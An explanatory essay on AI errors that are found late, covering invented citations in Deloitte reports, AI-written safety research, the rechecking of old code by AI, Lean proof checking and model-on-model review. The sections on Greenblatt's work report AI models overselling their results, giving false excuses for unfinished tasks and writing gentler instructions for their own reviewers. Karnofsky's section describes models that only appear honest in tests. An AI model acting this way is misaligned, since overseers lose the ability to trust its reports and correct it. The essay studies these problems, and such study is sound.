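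As in court filings, a real reference that doesn't support the claim attached to it is harder to find than an invented one. Zhao and colleagues think this error is also more common.

A false inference can be even harder to detect. For example, researchers might find that patients who took a drug had fewer heart attacks and conclude that the drug protects the heart. Every reference in their paper is real and every number is correct, but doctors mostly gave the drug to younger patients. To find the error, a reader has to think of age as an explanation and then probably obtain the original data. Even then, the researchers can reply that age explains only part of the difference, and the argument may go on for years.

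Invented references can also help expose other errors, because they suggest that the author didn't check the work. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of those they accepted. If every author ran a reference checker before submitting, the invented references would disappear, but the careless reasoning might remain, and editors would lose a useful warning.

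In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. A larger backlog doesn't necessarily contain more errors, since scientists may simply have more good ideas. But if AI produces hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, wrong ones will on average wait longer for the experiments that would refute them.

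The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have changed their rules for 2027 partly because, according to *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission must now include a video in which an author explains the work. The 2027 conference received 1,665 submissions, even with a limit of five per author, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two.

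The video should help to identify authors who don't understand their own papers. Such authors couldn't have noticed a flaw in the argument, so reviewers have reason to check their work more closely. But the video won't identify authors who understand their argument well and are still wrong.

### Two Deloitte reports

Governments and companies often buy advice because they lack the expertise to work out the answer themselves, and this also makes the advice hard for them to check. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. The report, dated 4 July 2025, was part of a contract worth A$440,000.

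Chris Rudge, who studies welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. Accounting Times reports that he noticed more than a dozen invented items attributed to his own colleagues. The Australian Financial Review published the story on 22 August, seven weeks after the report's date. Emails released by DEWR include the journalist's enquiry about an academic's concerns and the department's demand that Deloitte respond by the end of the day. The journalist wrote again the following week to ask about the court cases the report cited.

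The department posted a corrected version on 3 October. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) describes the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Deloitte admitted using AI, agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee and sent the department a written apology on 14 October. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) cites an unnamed source who said Deloitte's internal review had attributed the mistakes to human error. Deloitte had won contracts worth almost A$25 million from the department since 2021, so the damage to its reputation may have mattered more to the firm than the refund.

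A second case took longer to surface. In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a health workforce plan, for which it had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. The Independent, a local news site, reported in November that the plan contained at least four false citations. A researcher named in one of them said the cited paper didn't exist. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and it stood by its recommendations.

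In both cases, an outsider found the errors after a government had accepted and published the report. Publication was essential, because Rudge could hardly have found the invented work attributed to his colleagues if the report had been confidential. Much of the advice consultants give companies never reaches anyone outside the company.

### When advice turns out badly

We can't tell from the false citations whether Deloitte's recommendations were any good. Suppose the province follows its workforce plan and still has too few nurses in 2032. The plan may have been poor, or neighbouring provinces may have raised nurses' pay, or the government may have cut the budget halfway through. The province will never see what would have happened under a different plan.

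A client therefore learns little about the advice from a single bad outcome. Suppose sound advice leads to a good result 60% of the time and unsound advice 45% of the time. A client who initially thought the two equally likely should, after a bad result, raise the probability that the advice was unsound from 50% to only 58%. By the formula used earlier for missed loan payments, detecting the difference reliably would take about 170 decisions based on each kind of advice, and few clients make that many comparable decisions.

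Feedback works better when advice contains a specific prediction. If the plan's prediction is that a new training programme will produce 200 more nurses by 2028, the province can count them. It still can't be sure that the programme caused any increase, but a result of 20 would be hard to explain away. AI can easily write advice that avoids specific predictions, as human consultants have long done.

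### AI-written safety research

Much AI safety research consists of arguments that are hard to check, and some of it is about systems that don't exist yet. AI companies want AI models to do a growing share of this work.

In early 2025 John Wentworth, whose essay on iterative design appeared earlier, argued that this could end in disaster even if the models doing the research are not intentionally deceptive. His argument is roughly this.

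1. A company asks its AI models how to make a much more powerful system safe.
2. The models produce a solution that looks sound to the company's staff but doesn't work.
3. The company relies on the solution and uses AI to build the more powerful system.
4. The solution fails, and by then the system may be too powerful for anyone to correct.

In February 2025, Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, argued that a company can quickly test whether a change makes a model better at programming, discard the changes that don't help and train its models on the results, but can't quickly test whether a safety method will work on a system it hasn't built. He was answering the objection that if a model's safety ideas sound good but don't work, its ideas for building more powerful AI should fail too, so the company would never reach the third step.

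Suppose a company asks a model for 100 ways to make AI more capable and 100 ways to make a future system safe, and ten of each would work. Quick tests identify the ten that make AI more capable. The company relies on reviewers to judge the safety ideas, and they accept all ten that would work and half of the 90 that wouldn't. The company ends up with 55 safety ideas, 45 of which don't work, even though the model was equally good at both tasks.

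Demski worries that AI may be excellent at everything people can easily test and much worse just beyond that, so people will trust it too far. Demski once watched a software developer try an AI tool that built whole applications from a short description. The tool seemed like magic on simple examples, but after a few hours of harder ones the developer had lost most of the excitement. Demski expects later tools to remain impressive for days and then weeks before their faults appear, and in safety research this might take years.

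However, plausible errors may not decide the outcome. People can convince themselves that a bad safety plan is good without AI, and a company in a hurry might go ahead even if its models reported having no solution. Demski accepts that the argument depends partly on "I don't know" being a much better answer than a convincing mistake. It is much better only if someone at the company would slow down on hearing it.

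### Why safety is hard to measure

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares AI safety with car safety. Engineers can crash a test car and learn a lot about what would happen in a real accident. Drivers can then try the car on quiet roads, where a faulty steering wheel would probably show up. If a problem still gets through, a few people may be hurt before the manufacturer recalls the car.

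Karnofsky gives four reasons why a good test result means less for AI. A model that behaves better in tests may have become more honest or just better at appearing honest. A model that behaves well while people can correct it may not once it has more power than they do. Current models may lack the abilities that would cause problems, so studying them could be like testing a medicine only on mice. Finally, systems far more capable than people might behave in ways nobody can anticipate.

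Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to reduce their emissions during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars gave off up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that independent tests on real roads helped to expose this. The equivalent test for an AI system would be to give it a real opportunity to overpower people and watch what it did, which nobody can do safely.

These difficulties also apply to the research itself. A paper can honestly report that a safety method worked on every model tested, and a reader can replicate the result, but the method may still fail on the system it was meant for.

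### Slopolis

Ryan Greenblatt, who described how Claude oversold its work, uses the name "Slopolis" for a future in which AI models produce a lot of safety research that looks better than it is. In this scenario, reviewers can't tell good work from bad on the hardest questions, even though the models aren't plotting against anyone.

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that this would hurt safety research more than other AI research, because fixes made for commercial work may not carry over. He thinks the extra damage to safety work is modest now but will probably grow. He also expects that people will eventually have to hand over nearly all safety work to AI quickly, which would leave little time to find out that the work was poor.

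When Greenblatt used other models as reviewers, they gave a reasonable picture of straightforward work if he told them to be critical and to distrust the existing descriptions of it. But they often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for. Their scores could also be a poor guide to real progress, partly because attempts that involved cheating looked better despite achieving less.

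### Which safety research can people check?

One reply to Wentworth is that people can test much of this research on existing models. If an AI proposes a way to make models flatter users less, a company can try it on a current model and measure the result within days. Such testing works for a lot of useful research, including most attempts to reduce faults that models already show. It provides much less evidence about faults that would appear only in far more capable systems.

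Another reply is that checking work may be easier than producing it. A solution can take months to find but only an afternoon to verify, and computers can now check many mathematical proofs. In the earlier example, reviewers who rejected 95% of the bad safety ideas instead of half would accept only about five of them along with the ten good ones. But a proof about an AI system depends on assumptions about how the system works, which a proof checker can't verify. The reply is also weak for the most conceptual work, which Greenblatt expects to stay hard to check.

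Staff may also notice that the research is poor. People who use a tool every day, such as a program for finding faults in models, will probably discover if it doesn't work, as the developer in Demski's story did. Greenblatt noticed many of the failures he describes, though often only after he thought the work was going well. But he also disagrees with the many AI company employees who, he says, consider current models well aligned. Experts who disagree about models they use every day are unlikely to agree about a theory of future ones.

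| Kind of safety research | Can people test it on present models? | Is checking easier than producing? | Would staff notice poor work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing faults that models already show, such as flattery | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Tools for finding out what a model has learned | Partly, in cases where researchers already know the answer | Sometimes | Probably, if they use the tools often |
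| Mathematical proofs about AI systems | Some of the assumptions | Yes for the proof, often not for the assumptions | Sometimes |
| Arguments about how much more capable systems will behave | Only indirectly | Rarely | Perhaps not in time |

The replies are therefore strong for most everyday safety research but weak for the work in the last row of the table. That work may be a small part of safety research, but a company would have to rely on it when deciding whether to build a much more powerful system.

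The danger depends a lot on whether AI improves gradually, as OpenAI expects. If it does, a flawed safety method may start to fail mildly while people can still correct the system. Before anyone trains the next model, researchers could ask whoever proposes a theory, human or AI, to predict in writing how that model will behave. A theory whose predictions were wrong for several models would lose credibility before much depended on it. But a theory could correctly predict the effects of every small improvement and still fail at a large one, and a company racing its competitors may not wait for the results.

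## Whether later and better AI exposes earlier errors

Users, customers and courts usually find an error only after someone has relied on it. A better AI model might find it sooner. If a company keeps the contracts that its AI drafted in 2025, it can have a 2026 model reread them all, and that model could find a missing clause before anyone needs it. This may be the optimists' best answer to the problem of delayed harm, and the strongest evidence for it comes from computer security.

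### Flaws that had lasted for decades

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* how they used it to search for flaws in widely used programs. They gave the model a program and its source code and asked it to find a vulnerability. Each copy of the model focused on a different file, so that hundreds of copies wouldn't all find the same flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. If it found something, it wrote a report with steps to reproduce it, and another copy judged whether the flaw was real and important.

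The oldest flaw was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. It let an attacker crash machines over the internet. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it.

Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, had been there for 16 years. A common video format divides each frame into slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table showing which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The table used 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, so this did no harm. But if an attacker built a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them would also be numbered 65,535. FFmpeg would then treat a nonexistent part of the picture as real, write data in the wrong place in memory and crash.

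Ordinary use would never have revealed this flaw, and researchers had tested FFmpeg with millions of randomly generated videos without finding it. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a serious attack.

The searches were fairly cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

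Other AI tools have found old flaws. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) describes one that the security company Aisle found with its AI platform. Curl is a data transfer tool used on more than 30 billion devices, and the flaw had been in it since March 2001.

People wrote all of this code long before AI could, so these cases show how well AI can recheck old work, not how many AI errors it would find. The method should work just as well on AI-written code. It may work much less well outside software, because many security flaws are unusually easy to confirm. For example, a tool called AddressSanitizer raises an alarm when a program uses memory it shouldn't. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 bugs that an earlier model had found, and all of them were real. There is no comparable automatic check for an error such as a wrong notice period in a lease.

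A stronger model can also find many flaws that a weaker one missed. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla then found and fixed 271 while testing Mythos Preview on a later version. If all 271 were already there during the first search, Opus 4.6 found only about one in 13 of the combined total. The two searches may not have been equally thorough, but one model's failure to find flaws is weak evidence that none remain.

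### More discoveries than repairs

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records how many the company had reported by May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
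| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had fixed 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6%, but the number waiting for a fix tripled. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The count of fixes is probably too low, because maintainers don't always announce them. Outside security firms had reviewed only about one in six of the possible flaws by November, and Anthropic says this human review limits the pace.

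Repairs can be much faster when an organisation has staff to fix its own code. Business customers used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

Outsiders have questioned the figures. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic says it is withholding them because publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers.

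Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public list of flaws about five months into the project. The list showed 202 flaws as fixed and another 245 as withdrawn, while Anthropic's summary gave 421 as fixed. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high-severity, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but still considers AI tools very valuable for finding them.

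The maintainers of curl had a similar experience in November, when Anthropic sent them 45 vulnerability reports. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se) that they accepted only five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. A recheck can therefore produce plausible-looking errors of its own.

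Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem. Stenberg writes that AI tends to find bugs that no user has run into. A recheck is meant to find errors before they do harm, but many of these bugs may never have harmed anyone. Stenberg thought curl might leave the programme if the findings stayed this trivial.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics allows a more reliable kind of check. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. A mathematician or an AI writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof, and Lean's core, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and results already proved. Suppose a proof goes from *xy* = *xz* to *y* = *z*. That step fails if *x* is zero, so Lean rejects it unless the proof also shows that *x* isn't zero. A tired human reader might miss the gap, especially if the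 rest of the proof was well written.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle where the goal is to set *n* variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* attempts. Roughly, the hypothesis is that no method can solve every such puzzle in subexponential time, meaning time 2^*f*(*n*) where *f*(*n*) becomes a negligible fraction of *n* as *n* grows.

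Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that an OpenAI model found a faster method on 16 October and that OpenAI checked the proof in Lean the next day. Customer complaints could not have shown that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false. Hundreds of papers had used it to argue that other problems were hard. Most of those papers weren't wrong, because their results were conditional on the hypothesis, but their conclusions lost support.

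Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, explains exactly what Lean confirmed. Apart from a much smaller factor, the method takes time of at most

2^(*C* × *n* × (log log *n*)² / √(log *n*)),

where *C* is a constant. The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. OpenAI's paper also gives a faster time, with log log *n* instead of its square, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that. Someone who heard that the paper's result had passed Lean could easily assume that Lean had checked both.

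Lean also can't check whether the formal theorem means what people think it means. In this case, a person has to confirm that the puzzle in the Lean file is ordinary 3-SAT and that the file defines running time in the usual way. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which makes such a mistake very unlikely.

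Such a mistake occurred in a formal version of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. In a discussion on Lean Zulip (2025), a forum for Lean users, someone pointed out that the formal version did not exclude zero, which stays at zero forever. Lean would accept a short, valid disproof of that version, but it would have no bearing on the real conjecture.

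An AI can also change the problem without disclosing the change. Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that language models sometimes rewrite a problem to make it easier and prove the new version without showing that the two are equivalent. For high-stakes proofs, Lean's documentation recommends writing the theorem separately in a trusted environment, then using another tool to check that the submitted proof proves exactly that theorem.

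People still have to read the theorem, but this is much less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release in which a reader could check 12 statements instead of 249 pages. The checker can have faults too. In July 2026, Lean fixed a bug that let a malicious file pass off a false theorem as proved (Lean, 2026). A second checker didn't have that bug but had a different one, so a single file could get a false theorem past both.

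### When one model reviews another

Most work can't be written as a formal proof, and most mistakes don't make a program crash, so a recheck usually depends on a model's judgement. Ryan Greenblatt's AI reviewers often missed cheating and gave unreliable scores. He suggests in a post for Redwood Research that this was partly because they too readily accepted the first model's account of its own work.

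When a reviewer pointed out that part of a task was missing, the first model might reply that it had left that part for future work, or that it had run out of time, even though there was no time limit. Reviewers often accepted these excuses. Occasionally a misleading write-up fooled even a reviewer that had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Models that set up their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made their reviews much gentler.

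The reviews still helped. Reviewers often told a model that it was greatly overselling its results. Greenblatt combined the reviews with checklists and a separate planning model, which mostly stopped models from leaving tasks unfinished, although the work became slower and more bloated.

Greenblatt's reviewers were no more advanced than the models they reviewed, so a much stronger model might be harder to fool. It would still be sensible to show it the original request and the finished work before any explanation by the first model.

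Adding a second reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose 1,000 reports each contain one error, and two models each miss 20% of the errors. If each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

A correlation of 0 means one model's misses are unrelated to the other's, and a correlation of 1 means they miss exactly the same errors. The first reviewer alone would miss 200 errors.

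| Correlation | Errors both miss | Extra errors the second reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 |

A less accurate second reviewer can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one. A model that misses 40% of errors, independently of the first reviewer, would leave 80 undetected, while a model that misses 20%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's, would leave 120.

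Models trained on similar text by similar methods will probably share some mistakes, though the overlap may vary a lot between tasks. The evidence from security work is indirect and mixed. Garrity notes that several researchers sometimes report the same AI-discovered flaw, which suggests that their tools find, and perhaps miss, many of the same flaws.

The tools seem to have overlapped less on curl. daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) stresses that Mythos Preview found just one vulnerability. A later community effort found 18 more, some of them with Aisle's AI. Mythos Preview may not have examined all the same code, but other tools could find at least some of what it missed.

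A company could measure the correlation for its own work by planting errors in a sample of old documents, giving the documents to both reviewers and counting how many errors both missed.

### What a recheck needs

Software is easy to recheck because developers keep the code, and the code is usually enough to show the flaw. Other work often depends on information that nobody kept. Even a perfect model may not be able to find a wrong dose in a doctor's note once the recording of the visit is gone. A model also can't judge old advice about a lease if the chatbot's supplier deleted the conversation, or kept the conversation but not the lease.

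Rechecking old answers also costs money, and running the model may be the cheapest part. Suppose a company has a million old answers, of which 1% are wrong. A new model flags 80% of the wrong answers (8,000) and 5% of the correct ones (49,500). If a person takes ten minutes to check each flag and earns $50 an hour, the company pays about $60 in wages for every real error it finds. That may be worth paying to correct drug doses but not recipes. The company might also avoid looking for errors because it fears lawsuits.

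The newest models pose a different problem because no stronger model exists to check them. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, which used 2026 models to judge conversations from 2023 and 2024, raises this problem for monitoring the latest models as people use them. A developer can check its public models with a stronger unreleased model, but then it has nothing stronger to check the unreleased one.

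Growth in AI use increases the share of output that no stronger model has been available to check. If AI use doubles every six months, half of everything AI has ever produced is less than six months old. If a clearly better model appears only every six months, then just before each release, there has never been a stronger model to check about half of all AI output.

### Finding an error too late, or too publicly

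Rechecking is most useful when much of the harm is still to come. Finding a missing clause in the second year of a ten-year lease could save the tenant a lot of trouble, but finding it after the tenant has lost a lawsuit may achieve little. People also have to act on the correction, just as users have to install a security fix to be protected by it.

Rechecking can also make an old error more dangerous. SecurityWeek notes that there are no public reports of attackers exploiting any flaw in curl. But the models that find flaws are also getting better at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment.

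Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, because developers will be able to fix flaws before releasing new code, but they expect that the transition could be difficult. An attacker with a similar model doesn't have to wait for human review or write a careful report, and could find some of the 4,458 reported flaws before maintainers fix them.
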